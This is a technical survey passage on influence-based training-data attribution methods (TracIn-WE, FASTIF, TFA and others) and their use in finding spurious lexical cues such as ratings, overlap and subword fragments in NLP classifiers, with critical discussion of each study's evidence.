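A simpler comparison avoids some of these problems. In *Influence Tuning*, Han and Tsvetkov (2021) trained BERT to distinguish short texts from long ones and put one of two tokens at the start of each text. One token accompanied short texts 90% of the time, and the other accompanied long texts equally often. For a typical long text, they compared the influence of long training texts that started with the same token and long training texts that started with the other. If only length mattered, both groups should have been equally influential. The group with the same token scored 0.15 higher on average, measured by the cosine of gradients, which runs from −1 to 1.

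Both groups have the same label, so the label cannot explain the difference. Using the cosine keeps outliers from dominating. Han and Tsvetkov interpret the difference as a sign that the model relies on the token, and they propose a training method, influence tuning, that reduces this reliance. But the comparison does not rule out the effect of other features that accompany the cue. The researchers inserted the token themselves in this experiment, whereas in natural data the two groups could differ in many ways.

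Computing the scores has also become faster. *FASTIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) reduced the time for one input on the full MNLI training set from more than two hours to about a minute and a half, using four graphics cards. Much of the saving comes from scoring only the 1,000 training examples whose vectors are closest to the input's. These pairs already have more overlap than average, so a check for overlap would need to compare high-scoring and low-scoring pairs within the 1,000. Even a shortlist of 5,000 contained only about 20% of the most influential examples.

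Guo and colleagues used these faster scores to examine a classifier trained on HANS itself. Training pairs from the lexical overlap part of the dataset were noticeably more influential than the rest, both as helpful and as harmful examples. This resembles the two-sided pattern in the quadratic test but does not replicate it, because every pair in HANS has complete overlap.

### The need to suspect the cue first

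All these checks require the analyst to name a suspected cue first. Step 2 of the quadratic test needs a number for the cue in every training example, so the test can't find a cue such as overlap or negation unless the analyst has already thought of it. The cue must also appear in the text whose prediction the analyst chooses to explain.

*HILDIF* (Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) shows that the choice of input matters. They asked an expert whether influential MNLI examples shared a rule of thumb, such as overlap, with the input, and used the expert's ratings to generate more training data. When they chose inputs that contained overlap or an unbroken run of the premise's words, most of the influential examples followed the same rule, and the exceptions were easy to spot. With random inputs, most comparisons were difficult because the examples followed several rules or none.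 Accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs rose from 1.0% to 20.8% with the chosen inputs, but only to 2.1% with random ones. These figures are rough because one expert supplied all the ratings and there were only five inputs.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the limit with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some models on images with a planted cue, such as a hospital tag on X-rays from one age group, and others on images without it. When the input contained the tag, tagged images made up a larger share of the most influential training images for the model that relied on the tag than for the model that did not. When the input had no tag, their statistical test on the rankings could not distinguish the two kinds of model. The test compared how often the top-ranked training images had the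 same class as the input.

They also asked 200 people to rate on a five-point scale whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. When the explanation consisted of influential training images, the median rating was 3 for both the normal model and the one that relied on a planted cue. The medians were the same among participants whom the researchers had told about possible cues. People who know what to look for may therefore still fail to find it by inspecting whole examples. Cues might be easier or harder to find in text than in images, but the task is similar. Pezeshkpour and colleagues note that someone reading a list of influential examples still has to work out which of their features mattered.

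## Splitting an influence score into tokens and subword fragments

TracIn-WE, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2022, helps identify which features of an influential training text mattered. It applies TracIn, which sums dot products of gradients over training checkpoints, to the embedding table alone. The score for a pair of texts is then a sum with one term for each token they share, and the token with the largest term is a possible cue.

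### Scoring each shared token

BERT's embedding table has a row for each of its 30,000 tokens, but classifying a tweet uses only the rows for the tokens in that tweet. Changing the row for "##oft" has no effect on the loss for a tweet without that fragment, so the gradient for that row is exactly zero. The dot product of two texts' gradients therefore has nonzero terms only for tokens that occur in both:

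$$\text{TracIn-WE}(x, x') = \sum_{w \,\in\, x \cap x'} g_w(x) \cdot g_w(x')$$

Here $g_w(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on text $x$ with respect to the vector of token $w$. If $w$ occurs several times, $g_w(x)$ is the sum of the gradients from all its positions. The full score also multiplies by the learning rate and sums over checkpoints. According to Yeh and colleagues, two sentences typically share fewer than five tokens, so the sum over shared tokens has few terms even though the table has 23 million parameters.

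The paper puts a minus sign in front of this formula, but its tables match the plain dot product above. When a training text and a test text have opposite labels, their gradients for an important shared word usually point in opposite directions, so the dot product is negative. A minus sign would make the score positive, but the tables give such pairs negative scores and list them as opposing examples.

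Suppose a classifier has one weight per token and scores a text for "toxic" by adding up the weights of its tokens. The derivative of the loss with respect to each of those weights is the residual, which for a toxic text is the predicted probability of "toxic" minus 1. If the model gives a toxic training tweet a probability of 0.6 and a toxic test tweet 0.5, the residuals are −0.4 and −0.5. If both tweets contain "the" and "##oft", the formula gives each of these tokens a score of $(-0.4) \times (-0.5) = 0.2$.

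This calculation does not use the weights themselves, so "##oft" would get 0.2 even if its weight were zero and the classifier did not use it. A token's score estimates how much a training step on one text, acting through that token, would help with the other text. It does not measure how much the classifier relies on the token.

### Why curvature favours rare fragments

An influence function would also divide by the curvature of the loss. The simplest version treats each weight separately, using only the diagonal of the Hessian. In the linear classifier, a training text with predicted probability $p$ adds $p(1-p)$ to the curvature of the weight for each token it contains and nothing for the others. If $p(1-p)$ is about 0.25 for every text, a word that occurs in 80% of the texts has an average curvature of 0.20, and a fragment that occurs in 4% of them has 0.01. Adding a damping term of 0.01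 raises these to 0.21 and 0.02.

| Token | Share of training texts | Dot product | Curvature with damping | Score after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 80% | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| ##oft | 4% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 |

The fragment now scores about ten times as high as the common word because few other texts constrain the weight of "##oft". Rare fragments therefore tend to come first in a curvature-weighted ranking, whether or not they mislead the classifier. Damping limits this effect, since no token in this example can score above $0.2/0.01 = 20$, however rare.

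Treating the weights separately also exaggerates the scores of fragments from the same word. Suppose "peoples" and "##oft" occur only together, in the name "PeopleSoft", and each has a curvature of 0.01 before damping. The data then constrain only the sum of their weights. The curvature in the direction that raises both weights equally is 0.02, or 0.03 with damping, so the full Hessian gives each fragment a score of $0.2/0.03 \approx 6.7$ instead of 10.

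TracIn-WE omits curvature, so its scores correspond to the dot products in the table. Yeh and colleagues considered the embedding table too large for an influence function on it to be computationally feasible.

### How context changes a token's score

In a real network, the gradient reaches the embedding table through all the layers above it, so a token's score depends on how it is used in both texts. In one of the paper's examples, a training comment labeled "non-toxic" includes "you're too lazy to fix tags yourself" and finishes with "end it. kill it now." Yeh and colleagues compared it with two toxic test comments. The first calls its reader "too lazy to remember anything" and mentions ending conversations. The second mentions "the lazy days of summer" and then urges the reader to end their life.

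| Shared token | Score with the first comment | Score with the second comment |
|---|---|---|
| lazy | −7.6 | −0.25 |
| end | −0.3 | −3.12 |
| you | −0.3 | 0.25 |
| to | −0.15 | 0.54 |
| too | −0.3 | Not shared |
| Start and end markers | −0.35 | −0.40 |
| Total | −9.2 | −3.45 |

The listed scores do not quite add up to the totals, presumably because of rounding and tokens the paper leaves out. The training comment opposes the toxic label in both cases, but "lazy" accounts for 83% of the total in the first and "end" accounts for 90% in the second. Each word matters most where both comments use it similarly. A single score for the whole training comment would not show this difference.

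A similar comparison for the word "not" uses invented premise–hypothesis pairs and an existing NLI model. In the reference pair, the premise is that someone finds a man annoying, and the hypothesis "I do not like him" follows from it.

| Text containing "not" in the other pair | Label of the other pair | Score for "not" |
|---|---|---|
| I do not like to read. | Entailment | 0.34 |
| I do not hate burying myself in books. | Contradiction | −0.12 |
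| She not only started playing the piano … | Entailment | −0.05 |

The model's output was about equally sensitive to "not" in all these pairs, so Yeh and colleagues attribute the differences in score to context. The first two texts use "not" for negation, and the sign of the score depends on whether the labels match. The third uses it in "not only", where it negates nothing. A model that treated "not" as a sign of contradiction regardless of its meaning should have produced a clearly positive score for the third pair, because its label is also entailment. But these are only a few sentences, and the third pair has "not" in the premise instead of the hypothesis, which might also explain the low score.

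A sum over shared tokens can detect influence even between texts that use different words. BERT places a marker at the start and end of every input, so any two texts share at least those two tokens, and the markers' gradients depend on the whole input. In another invented example, the markers contribute 1.15 to the score for "I don't like him" and "She doesn't love to read", which follow from similarly worded premises. They contribute −0.05 for a pair with an unrelated meaning.

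When the influence comes through the markers, however, TracIn-WE cannot assign it to any word. Yeh and colleagues also tried a variant that matches different words when their vectors are similar, which would let words explain the score again. They report that it performed about as well as the original, but their table shows far weaker results.

### The cancellation effect and the deletion tests

Yeh and colleagues chose the embedding table because they believed that later layers suffer from a cancellation effect. Suppose 1,000 training texts each push a parameter by one unit, 505 of them up and 495 down. The parameter moves only 10 units in total, so it has little to do with what the model learned. Yet every text's full push goes into its influence score, which adds large terms that mean little. They measure this for a set of weights $W$ with a ratio:

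$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \sum_i \eta_c \lVert \nabla_W \ell_i \rVert}{\sum_c \lVert W_{c+1} - W_c \rVert}$$

The numerator sums the sizes of the individual pushes over checkpoints $c$ and training texts $i$, and the denominator sums the distances the weights actually moved. In the invented example, the ratio is 100.

They computed it for a small convolutional network trained on AG News. Then, for each layer, they deleted the training texts with the most supportive scores and retrained the network. The last column gives the average change in the probability of the correct label, in percentage points.

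| Layer | Cancellation ratio | Average cosine between two texts' gradients | Change after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 1,863 | 0.035 | −7.7 |
| Second | 2,019 | 0.075 | −7.5 |
| Third | 3,126 | 0.21 | +1.2 |
| Last | 2,966 | 0.23 | −1.6 |

The embedding scores did slightly better than scores from all layers together, for which the change was −6.5 points. Later layers may discriminate poorly because the gradients of unrelated texts are more alike there, as the third column shows. But with only four layers, the experiment cannot separate the effect of cancellation from the effects of everything else that changes with depth.

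The main tests used BERT. For each test text, Yeh and colleagues deleted between 10 and 100 of the most supportive training texts out of 50,000 and retrained ten times at each step. For MNLI, they deleted between 20 and 5,000 of the 433,000 pairs. The table again shows the average change in percentage points. The TF-IDF method multiplies a plain measure of shared words by how badly the model fits both texts.

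| Model and data | TracIn-WE | TF-IDF | TracIn on the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small BERT, toxic comments | −10.0 | −6.7 | −1.3 |
| Small BERT, AG News | −16.6 | −9.0 | −2.1 |
| BERT, MNLI | −19.8 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | −3.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The MNLI figure is for a version of TracIn-WE that needs less computation because it keeps only the ten tokens with the largest gradients in each text. On the two smaller datasets, this version performed about as well as the full method. Deleting opposing texts also raised the probability of the correct label, as expected, by 13 to 17 points for the three BERT models.

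The TF-IDF results show that much of the advantage over the last layer on toxic comments and AG News comes from matching words. On MNLI, where one negation can reverse the answer, matching words achieved almost nothing and the gradients were essential. The RoBERTa result is less certain because its standard deviation was 1.5 points. All these models also suited TracIn, because the researchers trained them with stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam.

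Another test searched only the 5,000 toxicity training comments with the least word overlap. With the embeddings trainable, deleting the top-ranked comments did not have the expected effect for any of the methods. With the embeddings frozen, deleting TracIn-WE's top-ranked comments lowered the probability by 1.8 points, compared with 0.6 for the last layer. This would fit with frozen embeddings letting an association spread to other tokens. TracIn-WE lost its advantage when the researchers removed common tokens, including the start and end markers, from the score.

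None of these deletions tests whether the method picked the right token within a text, though a smaller experiment by Yeh and colleagues comes closer. They took 40 comments that a toxicity classifier had misclassified with moderate confidence. For each one, they found the 200 training comments that most opposed the correct label, replaced the most opposing word in each with a blank filler token, and retrained the classifier. This corrected the mistake 70% of the time, compared with 30% when they chose comments and words using influence scores from the last layer.

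Retraining on unchanged data already corrected 30%, so using the last-layer scores gave no further improvement, and the word replacements account for about 40 percentage points of TracIn-WE's correction rate. The result does not show how much of that improvement depended on choosing the right word, because there was no control that replaced a random word in the same 200 comments.

### PeopleSoft and other fragments

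The best-known example of fragments in influence scores comes from a search for labelling errors in AG News. Yeh and colleagues collected the training stories that were hard to learn, meaning that 20 trained models got them wrong at least 40% of the time. They then computed a distance between each pair of stories, using the TracIn-WE score $I(a,b)$ on the convolutional network:

$$d(a,b) = \max\left(1 - \frac{I(a,b)}{\sqrt{I(a,a)\, I(b,b)}},\; 0\right)$$

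Stories that strongly support each other are close together. Clustering by this distance gave 31 groups of at least three stories. One group was about the software company Oracle's hostile $7.7 billion bid for its rival PeopleSoft. The tokens that contributed most to the scores in this group were "peoples" and "##oft". The paper's table lists the stories' true label as business and their predicted label as science and technology.

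The company's name may have acted as a spurious cue. A software company appears in many technology stories, so a network could learn to associate its name with technology and then misclassify a story about a takeover. The story would still belong in the business section if it named a steel company instead of PeopleSoft, so under Eisenstein's criterion the name is irrelevant to the correct label. BERT's vocabulary has a single token for "microsoft", so if the network used the same vocabulary, PeopleSoft and Microsoft shared no token, although the fragment "##oft" might suggest a connection.

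Yeh and colleagues present the group as a labelling problem. A story about one software company buying another fits both categories, and if similar stories have different labels in the training data, some of them will always look wrong. It is also unclear which label these stories have in the dataset. Two other groups consist of almost identical sentences about corporate software. The researchers call the labelling of these groups inconsistent, but list the same true label for both in their table. "True" may therefore mean the label that the researchers thought correct. If so, the PeopleSoft stories may be labelled as technology in the dataset, and the network could have learned that label.

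Both explanations may be right, since inconsistent labels are one way for a company name to become associated with the wrong category. The token scores cannot settle the question, because any group of stories about one company will share its name, and TracIn-WE can only credit shared tokens. The fact that the two fragments ranked above "Oracle", which the stories also share, is more informative. Two further checks would be to count the labels of all training stories that mention PeopleSoft and to see whether the prediction changes when another company's name replaces it. The paper reports neither.

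A less familiar example in the same paper gives better evidence about fragments. A non-toxic test comment on a Wikipedia talk page accuses someone of "not assimilating" the lesson of a ban. The training comments that most supported the non-toxic label included one about the politician François Asselineau and one addressed to a user called Asspro. The comments that most opposed the label contained "pain in the ass" and "jack ass". The token "ass" contributed most in all four training comments.

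The paper does not show how the tokenizer split these words, but "ass" can only be a shared token if it is the first fragment of "assimilating", "Asselineau" and "Asspro". This example shows more of the mechanism than the misclassified words "antimicrosoft" and "overseasoned" did, because it links an unrelated word to particular training texts through a fragment. But it does not include the model's prediction for the comment, and nobody retrained the model without the insults to see whether that prediction changed.

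### The dispute over layers

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute both the cancellation argument and the preference for embeddings. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and three larger language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on small samples of eight language-understanding datasets after flipping 20% of the training labels. They scored every training text by its average influence on a validation set, removed the 30% with the lowest scores and retrained. Scores computed from a good layer should be low for the texts with flipped labels, so removing those texts should raise accuracy.

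The embeddings did have the least cancellation. But with ordinary averaging, accuracy did not fall clearly as the ratio rose, as it should have if cancellation made scores worse. The correlation between the two was between −0.3 and 0.2, depending on the model and the influence method. Vitel and Chhabra also prove that including weights with high cancellation can sometimes separate a mislabelled text from a clean one more sharply. They acknowledge that in other cases it separates them less sharply, so the proof shows only that including these weights is not always harmful.

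The best layers were often in the early or middle part of the network, especially for DataInf, the fast approximation of the influence function. The results for TracIn alone fit the original claim better. The table ranks each layer by accuracy after retraining, where 1 is best and ties are possible. The embedding row uses the ten-token version of TracIn-WE.

| Part of the model | RoBERTa | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
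|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First quarter of the layers | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Second quarter | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Third quarter | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Fourth quarter | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Classification layer | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The embeddings always rank first or second, and the classification layer is always last or tied for last. Despite the title, the disagreement is mainly about whether middle layers can beat the first layer. The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. With a voting scheme that used each validation text's scores to vote on which training texts to remove, TracIn on Mistral's classification layer rose from twelfth place to joint first among all methods and layers.

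Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for lexical cues. Vitel and Chhabra kept the embeddings frozen during training and computed their gradients only for the scores, so training could not store any association in the embedding table. Yeh and colleagues, by contrast, trained the embeddings in their main tests. The task also differed, since it involved finding texts with randomly flipped labels, which no particular token explains. A layer can be good at finding such texts but no help in identifying which word connects a training text to a prediction. The cancellation argument is now a weak reason for using the embeddings, but these experiments did not test the token scores themselves.

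### Scoring positions instead of shared tokens

Middle layers can also provide token scores. The weight gradient of a linear layer is a sum over the positions in a text, so its dot product with another gradient splits in the same way. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes a software library for influence analysis, writes the contribution of position $t$ in a training text as

$$s_t = g_t^\top R\, a_t$$

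where $a_t$ is the layer's input at that position, $g_t$ is the gradient at its output and $R$ holds the gradient of the text whose prediction needs explaining. For K-FAC and EK-FAC, $R$ also includes the correction for curvature. The contributions add up exactly to the whole text's score, and the two texts need not share any tokens.

The sum is exact, but its terms are harder to interpret than in TracIn-WE. Above the embedding table, the vector at each position already contains information from other tokens, so a high score at "##oft" may partly reflect its neighbours. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* warns that such a score does not measure the effect of deleting the token. The score from a BERT classifier's output layer cannot be split by token, because that layer's only input is the vector at the start marker.

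The same paper shows that the split can be useful even for ranking whole texts. In its experiments, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on invented facts, so that the training documents containing each fact were known. The relevant influence came from a few tokens in each document, and averaging over all the tokens diluted it. In one setting, with 50 documents per fact and many irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the questions, the dot product of gradients recovered only 1% of the right documents. Using only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30%.

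Changing the loss raised it to 35%, and the two changes together raised it to 100%. The new loss is the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, whose gradient is related to that of the cross-entropy by

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\, \nabla \ell_{\text{log-odds}}$$

With cross-entropy, a token that the model predicts with a probability of 0.99 keeps only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient, even if it states the fact in question. In a text classifier, each text has one label, so $1-p$ is the same for all its tokens, and switching to log-odds would not change their order within the text. But it would move well-fitted texts up the ranking, including those that the classifier gets right because of a cue.

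The documents that imitated the questions' wording also misled some methods, and reduced the success rate of TRAK, another gradient-based method, to nearly zero. A high score for a token can therefore reflect similar wording.

Leaving out the embedding table does not prevent this. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) left it out in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* to keep shared vocabulary from affecting their comparison. They rewrote five question-answering benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false and multiple choice. Gradients from different benchmarks with the same format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 after a correction for noise, while those from the same benchmark in different kinds of format had a cosine similarity near zero. Format is often a surface cue, so this sensitivity can help find such cues, but it also means that two texts can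 look related merely because their answers have the same form.

### Spans and labels

A cue may consist of several tokens together, such as a phrase. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP*, score a span $s$ by masking it in the training text and measuring how the gradient changes. In the sign convention used here, the influence of the span is

$$I_s = g_t^\top H^{-1}\left(g_i - g_{i \setminus s}\right)$$

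where $g_{i \setminus s}$ is the gradient for the training text with the span hidden. They also mask a span in the test text, which gives a score for one phrase's influence on the model's response to another. A version based on TracIn drops the inverse Hessian.

They tested these methods on two sets of reviews that give separate opinions on several subjects, such as a restaurant's food and its service. On one set, when they masked spans in both the training and test texts, 78% of the ten highest-ranked training texts had the same label as the test text, compared with 38% for whole texts. When they masked only the training span, the figure was 8.6%, far below chance. One possible reason is that a well-fitted text has a small gradient, so subtracting the larger gradient of its masked version reverses the sign. When they retrained without the highest-ranked texts, no method was consistently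 best, so it remains unclear whether the spans identified what had influenced the model.

Jain and colleagues remove labels instead of words. In their name-labelling task, every word has its own label, and segment influence estimates how the prediction for one word would change if a training word had no label. Computing the change exactly requires retraining the model with that label treated as unknown, summing over all its possible values. For a linear model, the estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the exact results. The method can trace the mislabelling of a football club as a location to training examples in which a club with a city in its name is mislabelled the same way.

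Segment influence does not apply directly to a toxicity classifier, because a tweet has only one label to remove. Retrieving the training words with the most similar vectors, which requires no gradients, also found the token that Jain and colleagues planted.

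## Finding unsuspected cues by highlighting tokens in training examples

A token score shows how one training text affected one prediction. To find a cue that nobody suspects, a developer has to collect these scores from many texts and look for tokens that recur. Pezeshkpour and colleagues proposed training-feature attribution (TFA) for this purpose, in the paper where they reported that the toxicity classifier reacted to "!" and "@". TFA first finds the training texts that influenced a prediction and then scores the tokens inside them.

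In the paper's invented example, a classifier labels the harmless tweet "yo! that's sick" as toxic. Feature attribution would highlight tokens in that tweet, and an influence ranking would return whole training tweets, such as "shut up!". TFA highlights the "!" in "shut up!".

### Scoring tokens by their effect on influence

TFA applies feature attribution to the influence score $I_i$ of training text $i$ instead of the model's output, and asks how that score would change if the text's tokens changed slightly. The score of token $w$ is the gradient with respect to its embedding $e_w$, averaged over the embedding's $D$ entries:

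$$a_w = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{\partial I_i}{\partial e_{w,d}}$$

This works with any influence score that has a gradient. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used two, both computed from BERT's last layer. One was RelatIF, the normalised influence function. The other was the closeness of the two texts' vectors, $-\lVert f_i - f_t \rVert^2$, for which the gradient is

$$\nabla_{e_w} I_i = -2\, J_w^\top (f_i - f_t)$$

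where $J_w$ describes how the training text's vector responds to the token's embedding. A token matters here if changing its embedding would move the training text toward or away from the text being classified. Unlike in TracIn-WE, the two texts need not share the token.

The average has a weakness. It measures the response to raising all the entries of an embedding by the same amount, which does not correspond to any natural change of word. Integrated gradients, the alternative they tested, compares the text with a neutral baseline $e'$ (a blank text, for example) and adds up the gradients along the straight path between them:

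$$\mathrm{IG}_w = (e_w - e'_w) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_w} I_i\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)\, d\alpha$$

These scores add up to the difference in influence between the text and the baseline, so each one is a token's share of that difference.

### Three outputs and a search procedure

TFA can present its results in three ways. A heatmap shows the most and least influential training texts with their important tokens highlighted. A token count takes the highest-scoring token from each of these texts and sorts the tokens by how often they occur. A logistic regression is trained to distinguish the most influential texts from the least influential using only their words, and its largest weights show which words best separate the two groups. The regression needs only the influence ranking, not gradients for individual tokens.

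The search for cues has four steps:

1. Assemble a validation set, either an ordinary random split or a small collection of deliberately difficult texts.
2. For each text in the set, apply feature attribution, rank the training examples by influence and score the tokens inside the influential ones.
3. Look for patterns. For single tokens, combine the token rankings across all the validation texts. For abstract patterns such as lexical overlap, read the heatmaps.
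4. Change the suspected feature in the validation texts and see whether the predictions change.

A raw token count favours words that are common everywhere, so step 3 should compare each count with how often the token comes first in ordinary training texts. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say they want tokens that appear disproportionately often, but the procedure they describe sorts by raw frequency.

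### Ratings in film reviews

The first test used a cue that other researchers had already reported, the numerical ratings in some IMDB reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that contained ratings. The classifier clearly relied on them. Removing the rating changed the predicted label in 9% of the test reviews, replacing each rating $r$ with $10 - r$ changed it in 34%, and giving every positive review a 1 and every negative review a 10 changed it in 38%.

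They then checked how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-ranked tokens for a review. For the token counts, they used the most and least influential tenths of the training set, about 1,000 reviews in all. The last column of the table shows results from a second test, on HANS. All figures are percentages.

| Method | IMDB: a number in the top five | HANS: top token shared by premise and hypothesis |
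|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| PMI | 20.0 | – |
| z-statistic | 0.0 | – |
| Feature attribution, gradients | 64.0 | – |
| Feature attribution, integrated gradients | 78.0 | – |
| RelatIF without token scores | 0.0 | 32.0 |
| TFA: distance and gradients | 84.0 | 71.6 |
| TFA: distance and integrated gradients | 53.0 | 80.9 |
| TFA: distance and logistic regression | 99.0 | – |
| TFA: RelatIF and gradients | 98.0 | 37.9 |
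| TFA: RelatIF and integrated gradients | 78.0 | 39.5 |
| TFA: RelatIF and logistic regression | 48.0 | – |

The best two hybrids almost always found the rating, but only three of the six beat integrated gradients. One tied with it and two did worse. The six averaged 77%, about the same as integrated gradients, which used no training data. A developer could not have predicted from the results that logistic regression works best with one ranking and worst with the other.

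The 0% result for RelatIF alone is also weaker evidence against it than it seems. To get a list of tokens from RelatIF, the researchers gave every token in a retrieved review equal importance, so the most frequent tokens ranked highest. These were presumably words such as "the". A person reading the retrieved reviews might still have noticed that many contained ratings.

The lists also don't come from comparable amounts of text. Feature attribution had to place the rating in the top five using a single review, while each TFA list summarised many reviews. Step 3 of the procedure could also be used to combine feature attributions across reviews. Since integrated gradients found a number in 78 of the 100 reviews, the combined list would probably contain numbers too.

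### Overlap in HANS

To study lexical overlap, Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs and examined HANS pairs that it wrongly labelled entailment. MNLI hypotheses usually contain some words that the premise lacks, unlike HANS hypotheses. A reader may spot the pattern if the highlighted tokens in influential MNLI pairs are mostly shared by the premise and hypothesis. One test pair had the premise "The banker is in a tall building" and the hypothesis "the banker is tall". An influential training pair combined "The red oak tree" with "Red oak yeah".

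Adding token scores to RelatIF raised the rate only slightly, from 32.0% to 37.9% or 39.5%, while the distance-based hybrids reached 71.6% and 80.9%. In the same group's earlier comparison, both rankings retrieved training pairs with nearly the same average overlap, so the gap probably comes more from the token scores than from the choice of pairs. The paper does not include a distance ranking without token scores, which would have settled this.

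A program written to look for overlap did the counting, so the result does not show that a person reading the heatmaps would recognise it. The choice of RelatIF with gradients for the remaining experiments is also odd, because distance with gradients did well on both datasets.

### Tokens in the toxicity data

Pezeshkpour and colleagues searched tweets for cues that nobody had reported. Earlier work had found that hate speech detectors give higher toxicity scores to tweets in African American Vernacular English, and the researchers wanted to know what in the data might cause such errors. The influential tweets behind correct predictions looked different from those behind incorrect ones, but they could not tell what was wrong with the tweets by reading them.

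The researchers combined token scores over misclassified tweets to produce two short lists. They left out words from a hate speech lexicon, since those are legitimate signs of toxicity. They then replaced each listed token with a mask and counted how many predicted labels changed.

| Token | Feature attribution list | TFA list | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | | Yes | 33.3% |
| you | Yes | Yes | 13.6% |
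| the | Yes | | 12.7% |
| is | | Yes | 12.5% |
| . | Yes | | 12.1% |
| : | Yes | | 11.1% |
| @ | Yes | Yes | 10.5% |
| ! | | Yes | 7.6% |
| & | Yes | | 7.1% |
| trash | | Yes | 5.0% |
| Random token | | | 1.8% |

Every token on either list mattered more than a random one. The lists are about equally good by this measure, averaging 13.8% for TFA and 11.2% for feature attribution. Without "white", the TFA average falls to 9.8%. "White" and "trash" may also be listed because of the insult "white trash", which is a fair reason to call a tweet offensive.

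TFA added "!", which feature attribution missed. PMI and the z-statistic also ranked "is", ".", "trash" and "the" highly. None of the tokens on the TFA list is distinctive of the dialect, so these cues do not explain the bias that prompted the search.

### The form of a yes/no question

In BoolQ, Pezeshkpour and colleagues noticed that when a question was answered wrongly, the influential training examples often shared its sentence structure. For the question "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential example asked whether Thai basil was the same as sweet basil. For each test question containing "same", they then fitted a logistic regression to separate the ten most influential examples from the ten least influential. "Same" had one of the ten largest weights for half of these questions.

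To verify the pattern, they reworded every question of the form "Is X the same as Y?". Changing it to "Is X and Y the same?" should not affect the answer, but 10% of the predictions changed. Only 23% of the predictions reversed when the question became "Is X different from Y?", although all of them should have.

The second result is more revealing. In 77% of cases, the classifier gave the same answer to two opposite questions, so its answer seems to depend little on whether the question is about sameness or difference. This is a serious fault, but it doesn't clearly show reliance on a question template, since the first rewording usually had no effect. The researchers also note that this question form does not correlate with either answer, so it falls outside their definition of an artifact. They found the pattern by reading whole influential examples, with the token weights as support.

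### Nine students look for planted cues

Detection rates say nothing about whether people can use these tools, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a small user study. They planted three kinds of cue in IMDB training reviews:

- Adjectives: positive reviews got one of six neutral words, such as "cinematic" or "bizarre".
- First names: names in positive reviews became one of six common ones, such as "Jacob" or "Emma".
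- Pronouns: male pronouns remained only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones.

In the test reviews, the adjectives and pronouns appeared with both labels, so they no longer indicated sentiment.

Nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning, all from the researchers' own institutions, each did three tasks. Each task paired one explanation method with one kind of cue and showed ten misclassified reviews. The students knew the cue would be the presence or absence of specific words, and they could type new text into the classifier to test their ideas.

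| Explanation | Cues identified | Correct label for the cue | Queries to the classifier | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples (RelatIF) | 3.7% | 100% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Feature attribution (integrated gradients) | 31.6% | 100% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| TFA (RelatIF and gradients) | 47.0% | 94.5% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The poor result for whole examples is convincing despite the small sample. The 3.7% average is what nine students would get if one found a third of the planted words and the other eight found none. Most students gave up early on this task.

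The difference between TFA and feature attribution is much less certain. The paper gives only averages, but if individual scores had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the difference between two averages of nine scores would have a standard error of about 14 points, nearly as large as the observed difference of 15. Random pairing could have given one method more of the easier cues. Students using TFA also queried the classifier more often, and this extra testing may explain some of their success.

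In Adebayo and colleagues' study of image classifiers, neither feature attribution nor influential examples got participants to reject a model that relied on a planted cue. The only method that succeeded measures a model's dependence on concepts the user names in advance, and it worked only when participants knew which cues were possible. Feature attribution also produced false alarms. On X-rays, the similarity between the highlighted area and a planted hospital tag (1 means identical) was 0.65 to 0.81 for models that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for models that did not. TFA takes its token scores from the same family of methods, so it could have the same fault. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, suggests that some explanations may work even for unknown cues.

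*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes a newer feature attribution method. It first identifies the attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) that matter for a prediction, then divides their contribution among the input's words. The paper doesn't compare this method with TFA, but it does compare it with integrated gradients and with LIME, which fits a simple model to a classifier's responses to altered inputs.

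### The validation set already contained the cue

The two tests with known cues used inputs chosen because they contained the cue. All 100 IMDB reviews had ratings, and all the HANS pairs had complete overlap. PMI and the z-statistic did not have this advantage, since they ranked the whole vocabulary of the training set. Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the IMDB comparison unequal. The 20% for PMI also means that one of the five tokens in a single list was a number, whereas the other figures are shares of test reviews.

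A fairer test would rank the tokens within each test review by their z-statistic. In the reported results, the z-statistic placed rating tokens among the ten highest in the entire vocabulary. At most nine tokens could rank above such a rating, and a review would need to contain five of them to push it out of the top five. For those ratings, this simple statistic might perform nearly as well as the best hybrids.

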